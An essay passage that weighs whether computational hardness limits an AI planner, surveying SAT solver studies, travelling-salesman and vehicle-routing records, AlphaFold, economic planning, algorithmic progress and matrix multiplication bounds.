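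Zhang, Ganesh, Vardi and colleagues measured how solving time grows within families of related formulas. They tested whether each of 766 hardware designs could reach a faulty state after K steps, for K up to 100. Like the formula for the courier's plan, each formula contains a copy of the rules for every step. A CDCL solver's time grew linearly for 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly for 268, and exponentially for 148, while 17 remained unclassified. These labels are based on the curves that best fit the solving times over the range tested.

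Neither the number of clauses per variable nor community structure separated the linear families from the exponential ones. Treewidth didn't either, because adding steps lengthens these formulas without increasing their treewidth. The solver mattered a great deal. With an older type of solver that doesn't learn clauses, only 169 families were linear and 236 were exponential.

Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, proposed a measure based on how solvers reason. A *proofdoor* divides an unsatisfiable formula into k chunks and attaches a summary to each, containing all the information needed for later chunks. Suppose each summary has at most c clauses, each of which depends on at most s clauses of the previous summary, and each chunk has width at most w. Singh and colleagues proved that the formula then has a resolution proof whose length is at most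 proportional to n × 3^(w+s) × k × c. This length is polynomial in n if w and s grow no faster than log n, and k and c no faster than n.

In most of the linear families that Zhang and colleagues could analyse, the summaries stayed small and the solver in effect learned them in order. In the exponential families, the summaries usually grew exponentially. The evidence on learning order is less clear. With one method of computing summaries, the order was perfect in 102 of the 133 linear families for which the check finished and in 7 of 18 exponential ones. With another method, it was perfect in 41 of 48 linear families and 3 of 4 exponential ones, but the check timed out on the other 24 exponential families.

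Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the order of the clauses and literals in the linear formulas. This barely changes the logical problem, but solving time rose by 738 per cent on average. A solver's speed therefore depends both on an instance's structure and on how well the solver's methods suit the way the instance is written.

Proofdoors are the most promising explanation so far, but they cover only unsatisfiable formulas. Both papers also come from overlapping groups of researchers. Proofdoors can't reliably predict whether a new formula will be easy, since computing one often takes too long, and deciding whether one with given limits exists is NP-hard. Singh and colleagues proved that no program can decide for every family of formulas whether it has polynomial-length proofs, so a complete test for easy families is impossible.

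### Which families planners meet

Hardness theorems describe families of instances, and a family that is hard for one method may be easy for another. The first premise of the argument about AI, that most tasks are computationally hard, therefore needs evidence about the families that planners encounter in practice.

We can expect planning problems in practice to include both easy and hard ones. People design factories, supply chains and circuits in modules so that they can understand them, which probably creates structure that a solver can use. An opponent, however, may deliberately choose problems with no known structure. Records of solvers on industrial problems are the most direct evidence, but people tend to formulate tasks they expect a solver to manage, so these records probably make planning in general look easier than it is.

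## Solver records on routing, scheduling, proteins and economic plans

Researchers have published results on large NP-hard instances since the 1950s. The most informative results include an *optimality gap*, the percentage by which a solution is, or may be, worse than the best possible. Researchers can put an upper limit on this gap without knowing the best solution, by proving that no solution can be better than some value.

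### Proving that a tour is nearly the shortest

Suppose a driver must visit six stops in two villages. Each village has three stops, all 2 kilometres from each other, and two stops in one village lie directly opposite two in the other, 20 kilometres away. If we draw a circle with a radius of 1 kilometre around each stop, the circles don't overlap. A tour has to enter and leave every circle, so it covers at least 2 kilometres inside each, or 12 in all. It must also cross the 18-kilometre-wide strip between the two sets of circles in both directions, which adds at least 36 kilometres, so no tour can be shorter than 48. The driver therefore knows, without looking at any other tours, that a 48-kilometre tour is optimal and that a 50-kilometre tour is at most 4.2 per cent too long.

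For large instances, solvers get such lower bounds from linear programs. As University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* explains, the program gives each link between two stops a value from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses the link. It minimizes the total length under rules that every tour obeys. For example, the values of the links at each stop must add up to 2, and those of the links leading out of any group of stops must add up to at least 2. The program's answer may not be a real tour, since it can use half of one link and half of another. But because every real tour obeys the rules, none can be shorter than the program's minimum.

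The solver then looks for more rules that all tours obey but the current answer breaks, adds them and solves the program again, which raises the bound. George Dantzig, Ray Fulkerson and Selmer Johnson introduced this *cutting-plane method* in 1954 to find the shortest tour of 49 US cities. When new rules stop helping, the solver uses *branch and bound*. It picks a link and splits the tours into those that use it and those that don't. Each group has a separate bound, often higher than the old one. The solver keeps splitting until no group can contain a tour shorter than the best one known.

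*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that a tour through 85,900 points from a chip design is the shortest possible. A heuristic program had already found the tour. A linear program with 18,312 extra constraints showed that it was at most 0.0007 per cent longer than the shortest tour, and branching then proved that no shorter one exists. The computation took more than 136 years of processor time, but another program can check the stored proof in about 24 days.

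### The last fraction of a per cent

In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the leading heuristic program for finding short tours, received a table of walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. Within an hour he had a tour of the bars that was 0.09 per cent longer than the shortest possible. By the next day he had found the shortest one, which takes 178 days to walk. Proving that no tour is shorter took until March 2025 and used about 44 years of processor time.

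University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* uses the bar tour to correct a newspaper's claim that a laptop would need 1,000 years to find the best route between 22 cities. The number of possible tours of the bars is about 2 followed by 367,308 zeros. The newspaper's figure is about right for a laptop that checks every order, but Held and Karp's method would solve the 22-city problem in about two seconds at a billion steps a second.

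The best-known unsolved travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest tour of 1,904,711 towns and research stations around the world. Yuichi Nagata found the shortest known tour in October 2025, according to the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*. It is 7,515,756 kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The best lower bound, from June 2007, shows that this tour is at most 0.0471 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. Gwern gives a gap of 0.0474 per cent "by 2007", but that figure combines the 2007 bound with a tour found in 2011. Helsgaun's tour of December 2003 was within 0.06 per cent of the same bound, and more than two decades of further search have shortened the tour by only 0.008 per cent.

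The table also includes figures from the University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs*, which covers tours of stars, and *Status of National TSP Instances*.

| Tour | Stops | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cities in Burma | 33,708 | 0.03% |
| Cities in China | 71,009 | 0.02% |
| Bars in South Korea | 81,998 | None |
| Stars | 119,614 | None |
| Stars | 250,000 | 0.0004% |
| Places around the world | 1,904,711 | 0.047% |
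| Stars | 2,079,471 | 0.0007% |
| Stars | 1,331,906,450 | 0.38% |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a tour is to solve. The Burmese tour hasn't been proved optimal, although it has less than a third as many stops as the largest solved star tour. A tour of 49,687 British pubs took about 250 years of processor time, nearly six times as much as the tour of Korean bars. The Korean computation used slower, more careful methods that cut the number of subproblems from 557,271 to 2,121, but the researchers can't rule out luck on this instance.

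A gap can also come from a weak lower bound, even when the tour is excellent. University of Waterloo's *1,331,906,450 Stars* attributes most of the 0.38 per cent gap to the bound. University of Waterloo's *250,000 Stars* reports that the linear program left a gap of 5.1 parsecs on a tour of 979,419 parsecs, and that branching removed only 0.9 parsecs of that gap.

These records contradict the second premise in Gwern's reconstruction, that agents can solve hard tasks only when the instances are small. They also support the idea that a more intelligent planner would have little to gain, at least on this task, since no AI could shorten the world tour by more than 0.0471 per cent. The gap is this small because people already have excellent software for finding short tours, so it may be larger on tasks without such software.

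### Delivery fleets and factory schedules

Most delivery firms must plan routes for many vans, each with limited capacity. This *vehicle routing problem* is much harder to solve exactly than planning a route for one van. According to CVRPLib, a public library of routing problems, researchers have proved optimal solutions for 61 of 100 standard instances with 100 to 1,000 customers. Instances with 1,000 to 10,000 customers are beyond exact methods.

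CVRPLib suggested in August 2025 that the best known solutions to most of the other 39 were probably optimal, since nobody had improved any of them since June 2021. CVRPLib's *Updates* (2026) records a better solution to one of the 39 in November 2026. Newer problems leave more room for improvement. In one, 1,000 customers must each receive a delivery within a set time window. Between 7 and 22 November 2026, competing teams shortened the best known plan with 36 vans by 2.2 per cent.

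The choice of method can matter more than the amount of computing power. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (2026) gives results from eight solvers on a vehicle-routing problem with 1,653 customers. The best plans from seven of them were within 0.7 per cent of each other in length, while the eighth solver's best plan was 9 per cent longer than the shortest. CVRPLib's organizers expect that even massive parallel computing would not let a fundamentally inferior method match better ones.

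The parcel company UPS uses such software, called ORION, to decide the order of stops for about 55,000 US drivers. In *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (2017), Chuck Holland, Jack Levis and colleagues estimate that ORION saves $300 million to $400 million a year. UPS has also reported driving about 100 million fewer miles a year, or roughly 7 miles per driver per working day. The savings were about half a per cent of the company's revenue in 2015, and 4 or 5 per cent of its operating profit. These are the company's own estimates, and they compare ORION with drivers' previous routes. They show that experienced people with older tools had left room for improvement, but not how close ORION's routes are to the best possible.

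Scheduling has stayed hard at much smaller sizes. In a *job-shop* problem, each job must pass through several machines in a given order, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Henry Fisher and Gerald Thompson published an instance with ten jobs and ten machines in 1963, and nobody proved a schedule for it optimal until Jacques Carlier and Éric Pinson did in 1989. Modern solvers need only seconds for it, but some instances with 20 or 30 jobs that Éric Taillard published in 1993 still had no schedule proven optimal thirty years later.

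Assigning departments to rooms is harder still if the aim is to minimize the total distance staff walk between them. In 2000, Kurt Anstreicher and colleagues solved a well-known instance with 30 departments, using hundreds of computers for a week, or about seven years of processor time. Heuristics had found the best layout long before. Exact solvers can therefore struggle with 30 items in one NP-hard problem and handle 100,000 in another.

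### How clause-learning solvers work

Unlike the older Davis–Putnam procedure, clause-learning solvers add a new clause after each contradiction. Suppose a manager's formula includes these rules:

- If Ann leads the project, Ben joins it.
- If Ben and Carl both join, the team meets on Monday.
- If Ben and Carl both join, the team does not meet on Monday.

A solver might proceed as follows:

1. It makes a guess, for example that Ann leads.
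2. It fills in everything that the guess forces. Here, Ben joins.
3. It keeps guessing and filling in. Suppose it makes three guesses about the budget, which have nothing to do with these rules, and then guesses that Carl joins. The team now both meets and doesn't meet on Monday, which is a contradiction.
4. It traces the contradiction back to its causes, which are that Ben and Carl both join. It adds a new clause to the formula: "Ben doesn't join or Carl doesn't join."
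5. It jumps back to the point where the new clause first forces something. That is straight after the guess about Ann, so it drops the three guesses about the budget and concludes that Carl doesn't join.

The older procedure would have changed only its last guess, and could then have run into the same contradiction again for each of the eight combinations of budget guesses.

*The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Fichte, Le Berre and colleagues, 2023) describes several additions that make this fast. The solver prefers to guess variables that appeared in recent contradictions. From time to time it drops all its guesses and restarts, but keeps what it has learned. It also deletes learned clauses that seem unlikely to be useful. In each clause, the solver watches two literals that could still be true and rereads the clause only when one of them becomes false, because until then the clause can't force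 anything. On early formulas for checking hardware, these solvers were up to a hundred times as fast as any other approach.

### Plans with millions of variables

The courier's formula in the section on planning theorems had ten variables. Rintanen's *Planning as Satisfiability* applies the same translation to standard problems from planning competitions. One, about airport traffic, has 13,840 possible actions and 14,770 facts. Rintanen's planner proved that no plan with 65 steps exists, using a formula with 1.12 million variables and 108 million clauses. It then found a plan with 85 steps, using 1.46 million variables and 142 million clauses. The shortest plan therefore has between 66 and 85 steps. As with tours, finding a good plan is usually much easier than proving that no better one exists.

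In another test, on scheduling satellites, the planner found a 20-step plan from a formula with almost 20 million variables. It took 14.5 seconds and never had to take back a guess, so the instance was easy despite its size. Rintanen attributes the planner's success on such tests more to their simple structure than to the planner itself, and expects that harder problems will need more complex rules for choosing guesses. The planner chooses its guesses by working backwards from the goal and picking an action that could achieve it as early as possible. This often worked far better than the general-purpose rules in other solvers, so knowing what the variables meant was an advantage.

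SAT solvers still fail on some competition formulas. The 2025 contest used 400 formulas and allowed 5,000 seconds for each. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner solved 327 and the runner-up 321. The best parallel solver solved 337, leaving 63 unsolved.

The 2026 results suggest how much extra computing power helps. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports that the best solver on a single processor core solved 276 formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The best on 32 cores solved 300 with 1,000 seconds each, and an 800-core system solved 301 with 200 seconds each. Compared with the single-core solver, the 32-core solver could use 6.4 times as much processor time per formula and solved 24 more. The 800-core system could use 32 times as much and solved 25 more, or about five more per doubling. The comparison is rough because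 the solvers differed and parallel solvers duplicate some work.

A better method can solve problems that more computing power can't. For example, a formula with 380 variables can state that 20 pigeons each have their own hole when there are only 19 holes. This is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the kind of reasoning behind clause learning needs exponentially many steps to refute such formulas. A program that detects that the pigeons are interchangeable can refute them quickly. The winners of both the single-core and the parallel contests in 2026 used a tool called Satsuma that looks for such symmetries.

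### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. In an essay that Gwern quotes, Ramez Naam wrote that "some important scenarios of protein folding are exponentially difficult". Theorists have proved a similar result for simplified models of folding.

The best-known model represents a protein as a string of beads on a grid, each either water-repelling or water-loving. Consecutive beads must occupy neighbouring positions on the grid, and no two beads can share a position. A fold scores one point for each pair of water-repelling beads that are neighbours on the grid but not on the string. For example, four water-repelling beads score nothing in a straight line but one point when bent into a square. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a three-dimensional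 grid is NP-hard. William Hart and Sorin Istrail had already found a fast method that guarantees about three-eighths of the best score for long chains.

In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the protein structures in CASP, a contest that uses structures laboratories have determined but not yet published. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. AlphaFold is a neural network trained on known structures. It compares a protein's sequence with those of its relatives in other species. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often accompanies a mutation in the other, so positions that change together are probably close in the folded protein.

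This success is consistent with Berger and Leighton's theorem, which covers every possible string of beads and requires the exact optimum. AlphaFold doesn't solve the grid problem, and its predictions come with no guarantee. It doesn't refute the grid model either, which was never meant to show how hard natural proteins are. Most natural proteins have to fold quickly and reliably to be useful to a cell, so evolution has presumably removed many sequences that would be hard to fold. Naam may also be right that some cases are exponentially difficult. But AlphaFold shows that a problem can be intractable in general and still allow accurate predictions for most cases biologists care about.

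AlphaFold's errors suggest that it relies on patterns in its data more than on the physics of folding:

- Its accuracy falls considerably when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare.
- Some proteins switch between two folds. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold found both folds for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data, even after they generated about 280,000 extra predictions.
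- Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions with raw experimental data and found substantial errors in about 10 per cent of those in which AlphaFold had the most confidence.

In the 2024 round of CASP, the assessors found that teams had correctly predicted the overall fold of every protein domain. RNA molecules without known relatives and antibodies bound to their targets remained much harder to predict. Extra computation helps with antibodies. AlphaFold 3 can generate many candidate structures and pick the one with the highest confidence score, and DeepMind found that accuracy was still rising at 1,000 random starts.

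### Planning a national economy

In his 2012 essay *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated the computation needed to optimize a national economic plan. He treated the plan as a linear program for deciding how much of each good to produce with limited resources. The standard methods he considered take time that grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of variables. The obstacle is this growth rather than NP-hardness, since linear programming is in P.

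The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in the 1980s. Shalizi wrote that a good commercial solver could handle 12 or 13 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop computer, then generously assumed it would take one second. But a realistic plan has to treat the same product in different places and at different times as different goods. With a thousand times as many variables, the computation would take about 30 billion times as long, or roughly a thousand years.

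Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, have argued since the early 1990s that planners can avoid this much computation. Most products need only a few others as direct inputs, so nearly all entries in the table of inputs are zero. Planners also don't need an exact answer, so they can start with the goods people want, add the inputs for those goods, then the inputs for those inputs, and stop when the additions become negligible.

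Suppose each of 12 million products has 100 direct inputs. Each round of the calculation then takes 1.2 billion steps. If every round adds half as much as the one before, 20 rounds leave an error of about one part in a million. At a billion steps a second, all 20 rounds take 24 seconds, or less than seven hours with a thousand times as many products.

This reply answers only part of Shalizi's argument. The calculation gives a consistent plan, in which every industry gets the inputs it needs, but Shalizi asked for the best plan, which also requires choosing which goods to make and how to make them. For such choices, Cockshott proposed a heuristic that repeatedly moves resources from surplus products to scarce ones. It should find a decent plan, but nobody has tested it on a whole economy.

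Star tours give some evidence that n^3.5 is too pessimistic for problems where most entries are zero. The lower bound for a tour of 265,637,087 stars came from a linear program with at least one variable per star, about 20 times as many as in Shalizi's example. Google's PDLP solver found an approximate solution accurate enough to show that the tour is at most 0.023 per cent longer than the shortest possible one. The University of Waterloo team reports that this was the largest model PDLP had solved. A linear program for an economy might be much harder to solve. Many economic decisions are also all-or-nothing, such as whether to build a steelworks, and adding such decisions to a linear program makes it NP-hard in general.

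Cockshott and Cottrell's case is strong on computing grounds if a decent plan is enough, but Shalizi's objection still has force if planners need the optimum, although firms in a market don't compute the optimum either.

### Problems that never reach a solver

All these records depend on someone writing the task in a form that a solver can handle. The Korean tour is optimal to the second only if its table of estimated walking times is exactly right. Traffic lights and closed doors would delay a real walker by far more than a second. A plan for 12 million products is only as good as the list of what each one needs.

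Failures also rarely enter the record. CVRPLib publishes improved solutions, so a team that searches for a month and finds none does not appear there. Firms have little reason to publicize optimization projects they abandoned.

Competition results, by contrast, may make solvers look worse than they are, because organizers look for formulas that separate good solvers from bad ones. The organizers of a related contest limited the number of easy instances in 2026 after solvers had finished many of the previous year's almost instantly, according to CRIL's *Benchmarks selection*. The 63 failures out of 400 in 2025 therefore don't mean solvers fail on a sixth of the formulas engineers give them.

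Accounts in which an AI gains decisive power involve tasks such as negotiation and war, which people seldom give to a solver as a single problem. Planners can optimize parts of these tasks, such as supply routes, but they can't list all of an opponent's options in advance and may not agree on how to score the outcome.

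## Records of algorithmic progress by people and by AI

In the first section's table, the planner got more computing power but kept the same method. A planner can also gain by finding a better method. Suppose a shopkeeper wants to know which run of consecutive days earned the most. A computer that adds up every possible run takes about n³ steps for n days. A better method goes through the days once and stores the best total for a run ending on each day. That total is the day's profit, plus the previous day's stored total if that is positive. If the daily profits are 3, −5, 4, −1 and 6, the stored totals are 3, −2, 4, 3 and 9. The largest is 9, so the best run earned 9. For a million days, at a billion steps a second, the first method takes about 32 years and the second takes a thousandth of a second.

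### A survey of 113 problems

Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, traced progress on this problem from the n³ method of 1977 to the one-pass method of 1982. They did the same for 113 problems that textbook authors considered important, using 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with n. For 110 of the problems, they compared the yearly reduction in steps with the yearly gain in processor speed.

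| Problem size | Median yearly improvement | Share improving faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 6% | 18% |
| A million | 15% | 30% |
| A billion | 28% | 43% |

The medians don't show how much progress varied between problems. Almost half of the problems saw little or no improvement at any size, while 14 per cent improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year because a later algorithm was exponentially faster than the first.

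The survey covers only exact algorithms, so it leaves out heuristics such as Helsgaun's program for the traveling salesman problem. Replacing one exponential method with another also doesn't count as progress in the survey. Held and Karp's method for the same problem, for example, doesn't count because it is still impractical for a thousand cities.

Progress has slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved the algorithms for 34 per cent of the problems then known. Sherry and Thompson suggest this may be because some algorithms had reached the theoretical optimum, the easy improvements had run out, or researchers had turned to approximation.

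### Old software on new computers

A *mixed-integer program* is a linear program in which some quantities must be whole numbers, such as how many steelworks to build. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) compared solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern computer, using the fastest solver from each period for each problem. The new solvers were about 50 times as fast on average on 105 mixed-integer programs that old and new solvers could both solve within a day, and about 9 times as fast on 56 linear programs. Old software ran about 20 times as fast on new machines as on old ones, so mixed-integer programming became about 1,000 times as fast in two decades. Some of the factor of 50 also reflects hardware, since the new solvers could use eight processor cores and most of the old ones only one.

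These averages leave out the problems that only the new solvers could finish. Of 240 standard mixed-integer programs, there were 149 that no old solver could solve within 24 hours on the modern computer, and the new solvers took 104 seconds on average (a geometric mean) to solve these. Extending the old solvers' time limit from 2 hours to 24 added only 14 solved problems, so better methods helped far more on these problems than twelve times the computation did.

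The comparison somewhat favours the new solvers, because their developers had tuned them on the same public collections and Koch and colleagues dropped problems that the new solvers couldn't finish in six hours. Koch and colleagues also show that a longer time limit can easily inflate the speed-up if a failure counts as having taken the full time allowed. On the 240 problems, the speed-up is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit.

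Larger claims should therefore be treated with caution. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) repeats an estimate that better methods alone made mixed-integer solvers 780,000 times as fast between 1991 and 2015. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) points out that the head of a solver company, who had an incentive to show large gains, analysed a similar 21-year record for linear programming.

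For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran modern satisfiability solvers on a computer from 1999. They used 200 formulas with a limit of 15 minutes each. The table counts a formula as solved if any of three solvers from the period solved it.

| | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 87 | 124 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 124 | 198 |

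New hardware alone increased the number of formulas solved by 37, and so did new software alone. Together they increased it by 111, so each made the other more useful. The equal gains from hardware and software depend on the choice of formulas, which had to be easy enough that old solvers might solve them.

Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. A post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias suggests that the two are comparable because faster computers let researchers try more ideas for algorithms. If that is right, an AI that thinks of better methods will still need a lot of computing power to find out which ones work.

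### Heuristics written by AI

Since 2023, AI systems have also been designing heuristics. Google DeepMind's FunSearch produced a rule for a packing problem in which each item must go into a box before the next appears. A standard rule puts each item into the fullest box with room for it. On test sequences of 5,000 items, this standard rule used about 4 per cent more boxes than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 0.7 per cent more. The new rule chooses a nearly full box only if the item fits very tightly, which avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill.

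FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, came out in May 2025. It starts from a working program and another program that scores it. Language models propose changes to the code, a computer runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google reported that a heuristic AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another result sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. These savings are small in percentage terms but worth a lot at Google's scale, and Google's engineers had already worked hard on both tasks.

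Contests give a more direct comparison with people. In the heuristic contests run by the Japanese site AtCoder, programmers compete for hours or weeks on optimization problems whose best solutions nobody knows. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI turned 40 of these problems into a benchmark called ALE-Bench, and entered an agent in live contests:

- In May 2025 Sakana's agent came 21st among about 1,000 entrants.
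- In July 2025 an OpenAI model came second in the AtCoder world finals, against 12 of the best human contestants. The winner, Przemysław Dębiak, scored about 9.5 per cent more.
- In December 2025 Sakana's agent won a four-hour contest with 804 entrants, using about $1,300 of computation.

In these contests, AI went from performing very well to placing first in seven months. AI can also reformulate problems so that solvers can handle them more efficiently. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses a language model to evolve such formulations for mixed-integer programs.

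All these systems need a program that can score each attempt quickly and with little compute, so, like the solvers, they have difficulty with tasks such as negotiation and war.

### Multiplying tables of numbers

Matrix multiplication shows both a large gain from better methods and a proven limit on further gains. A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. The standard way to multiply two square matrices of the same size is to take each row of the first with each column of the second, multiply them entry by entry and add up the results. For matrices with n rows and n columns, this takes n³ multiplications, or 8 when n is 2.

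In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with 7. If the first table has rows a b and c d, and the second has rows e f and g h, the seven products are:

- M₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- M₂ = (c + d)e
- M₃ = a(f − h)
- M₄ = d(g − e)
- M₅ = (a + b)h
- M₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- M₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

The top right entry of the answer should be af + bh, which is M₃ + M₅. The other three entries are M₁ + M₄ − M₅ + M₇, M₂ + M₄, and M₁ − M₂ + M₃ + M₆.

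The letters can also stand for blocks of a larger table, and the same trick then works inside each block. Each time n doubles, the number of multiplications grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8, so it grows as n^2.81 instead of n³.

AI systems have looked for better small identities of this kind. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) treated the search as a game in which each move uses up one multiplication. Strassen's method, used twice, multiplies two 4 × 4 tables with 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor needed 47, but only in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 that works for ordinary and complex numbers. Abraham Waksman had needed only 46 in 1970, though some reports called AlphaEvolve's method the first improvement in 56 years. Waksman's method assumes that xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of blocks of numbers, so it can't be repeated inside larger tables.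 Repeating AlphaEvolve's method gives an exponent of 2.79.

Theorists had already reached much lower exponents. The *exponent of matrix multiplication*, written ω, is the lowest power of n that a method's number of steps can approach as n grows. As Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain, ω can't be below 2, because a method must write down the n² entries of the answer. Strassen reached 2.48 in 1986 with his "laser method", according to Quanta Magazine (2024), and others refined it for four decades. The last column of the table ignores constant factors, which the next part covers.

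| Year | Upper limit on ω | Steps for tables with a million rows |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | 1,000,000 trillion |
| 1969 | 2.81 | 70,000 trillion |
| 1986 | 2.48 | 760 trillion |
| 1987 | 2.3755 | 179 trillion |
| 2020 | 2.37286 | 173 trillion |
| Early 2026 | 2.371177 | 169 trillion |
| October 2026 | 2.25 | 32 trillion |

OpenAI released the last of these results in October 2026, in the same collection as its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The matrix result used a new approach based on polynomials, which are expressions such as 3 + 2z. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, builds up to the main idea from a simple trick. Suppose A has to be multiplied by P₁, P₂, P₃ and P₄, and all five have the form a + bz. Three multiplications are enough:

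1. Compute W₁ = A(P₁ − zP₂), W₂ = A(P₂ − zP₃) and W₃ = A(P₃ − zP₄).
2. Add W₁ + zW₂ + z²W₃. The middle terms cancel, which leaves AP₁ − z³AP₄.
3. AP₁ contains no power above z², and z³AP₄ none below z³, so both products can be read off the sum.
4. W₁ and AP₁ then give AP₂, and W₂ and AP₂ give AP₃.

This saves nothing yet, because the polynomials in step 1 are longer than the original ones. But in a longer chain, a gap opens between the two products that survive in step 2, and part of another product fits into it. A chain of c multiplications then yields c + 2 products. By repeating the trick in many variables, Pass gets exponents arbitrarily close to (3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) ÷ log(1 + 2/c). For c = 10 this is 2.367, which beats the old record. As c grows, the value approaches 3/2 × 3/2, or 9/4.

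Theorists had shown that broad generalizations of the laser method could never get below about 2.308, but this limit turned out to apply only to that approach. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) then proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that OpenAI's ingredients couldn't get below 9/4. Their proof left open whether another new approach could.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI proved that no method of multiplying n × n tables has an exponent below 9/4. The best earlier results had shown only that some constant times n² operations are necessary. According to Aaronson, many of his colleagues had been extremely confident that ω, the lowest possible exponent, was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument, which concerns networks of tiny components that check whether all the words in a list are different. A method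 with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to shrink these networks repeatedly, until they were smaller than another theorem allows.

The theorem applies to any method that uses ordinary arithmetic and works for every pair of tables. Such a method needs at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications and divisions for tables with n rows, not counting additions. For a million rows, that is about 16 trillion, and no amount of intelligence can reduce it. But a planner whose tables are mostly zeros can use a method specific to such tables, which needs far fewer operations.

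The better exponent also makes extra computing power more valuable. With a thousand times the power, tables can be 22 times as large, compared with 10 times as large when the work grows as n³.

### Algorithms too slow to use

These growth rates leave out *constant factors*, the fixed numbers that multiply n³ or n^(9/4) to give the actual number of steps. Strassen's method replaces one multiplication with 14 extra additions and subtractions. If a computer applies it all the way down to single numbers, it takes about 5 per cent more operations than the ordinary method for tables with 512 rows, but 8 per cent fewer for tables with 1,024 rows. In practice, programs switch to the ordinary method for small blocks, so they benefit at smaller table sizes.

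The constants in the newer methods are enormous. OpenAI's proof of the 9/4 bound showed that fast methods exist but did not construct one, and Xie notes that it gives no table size at which they would be competitive. Pass soon gave an explicit algorithm, as did Shpilka (2026) in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass calls his own "galactic", theorists' word for an algorithm that is faster than its rivals only at sizes nobody will ever need. If the constant were a trillion, an n^(9/4) method would beat the n³ method only for tables with more than 10¹⁶ rows, which no computer could store.

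OpenAI's October method for multiplying two n-digit numbers is a more extreme case. The old record was about n log n steps, and Aaronson gives the new one as roughly n × (log n)^0.9999999999999. Even if both methods had the same constant factor, the new one would take 1 per cent fewer steps only if log n itself had about 43 billion digits.

Such cases seem to be unusual. Sherry and Thompson reconstructed the number of steps for the first and last algorithms on 65 per cent of their problems, and found that constant factors had generally not increased as growth rates improved. They warn that constant factors may be worse for the more complicated algorithms, whose steps are harder to count.

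AlphaTensor avoided the problem by searching for methods that ran fast on particular chips. On large tables, some of the methods it found were 10 to 20 per cent faster than commonly used ones. The gain was modest, but people could use it immediately.

### Successes, failures and forecasts

Like solver records, records of algorithmic progress mostly leave out failures. Two AI projects give some idea of how often attempts to find a better method succeed. Google tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution on about three-quarters of them and improved on it for about a fifth. OpenAI's success rate was probably lower. 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions, and that its public collection covered 375 groups of results by 24 November. Experts had failed for decades to answer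 many of those questions, so even one success in ten is remarkable, but that rate is too low to expect a breakthrough on any particular problem.

A problem's own history is also a poor guide to its future. Within five years, people discovered the one-pass method for finding the best run of days, which can't be improved much because a computer has to read every number at least once. In early 2026, matrix multiplication looked almost as settled. At the average rate of progress since 1987, its exponent would have taken another 1,100 years to reach 9/4, but an AI got it there within months and then proved that it can't go any lower.

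## Attempts to break encryption

Encryption is the hardest test of the claim that real problems have exploitable structure. Cryptographers look for problems with no structure that would help an attacker, whereas nobody designs delivery routes to be hard to plan. Spies and criminals have strong reasons to find structure in the cryptographers' problems anyway, and AI companies now try their models on them.

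### Problems that are nearly always hard

A *cipher* scrambles a message using a secret number, the *key*. Computers pick keys at random, so nearly every key has to be hard to find. Proving that some keys are hard to find would not make a bank's messages secure if an attacker could find 999 out of every 1,000 keys.

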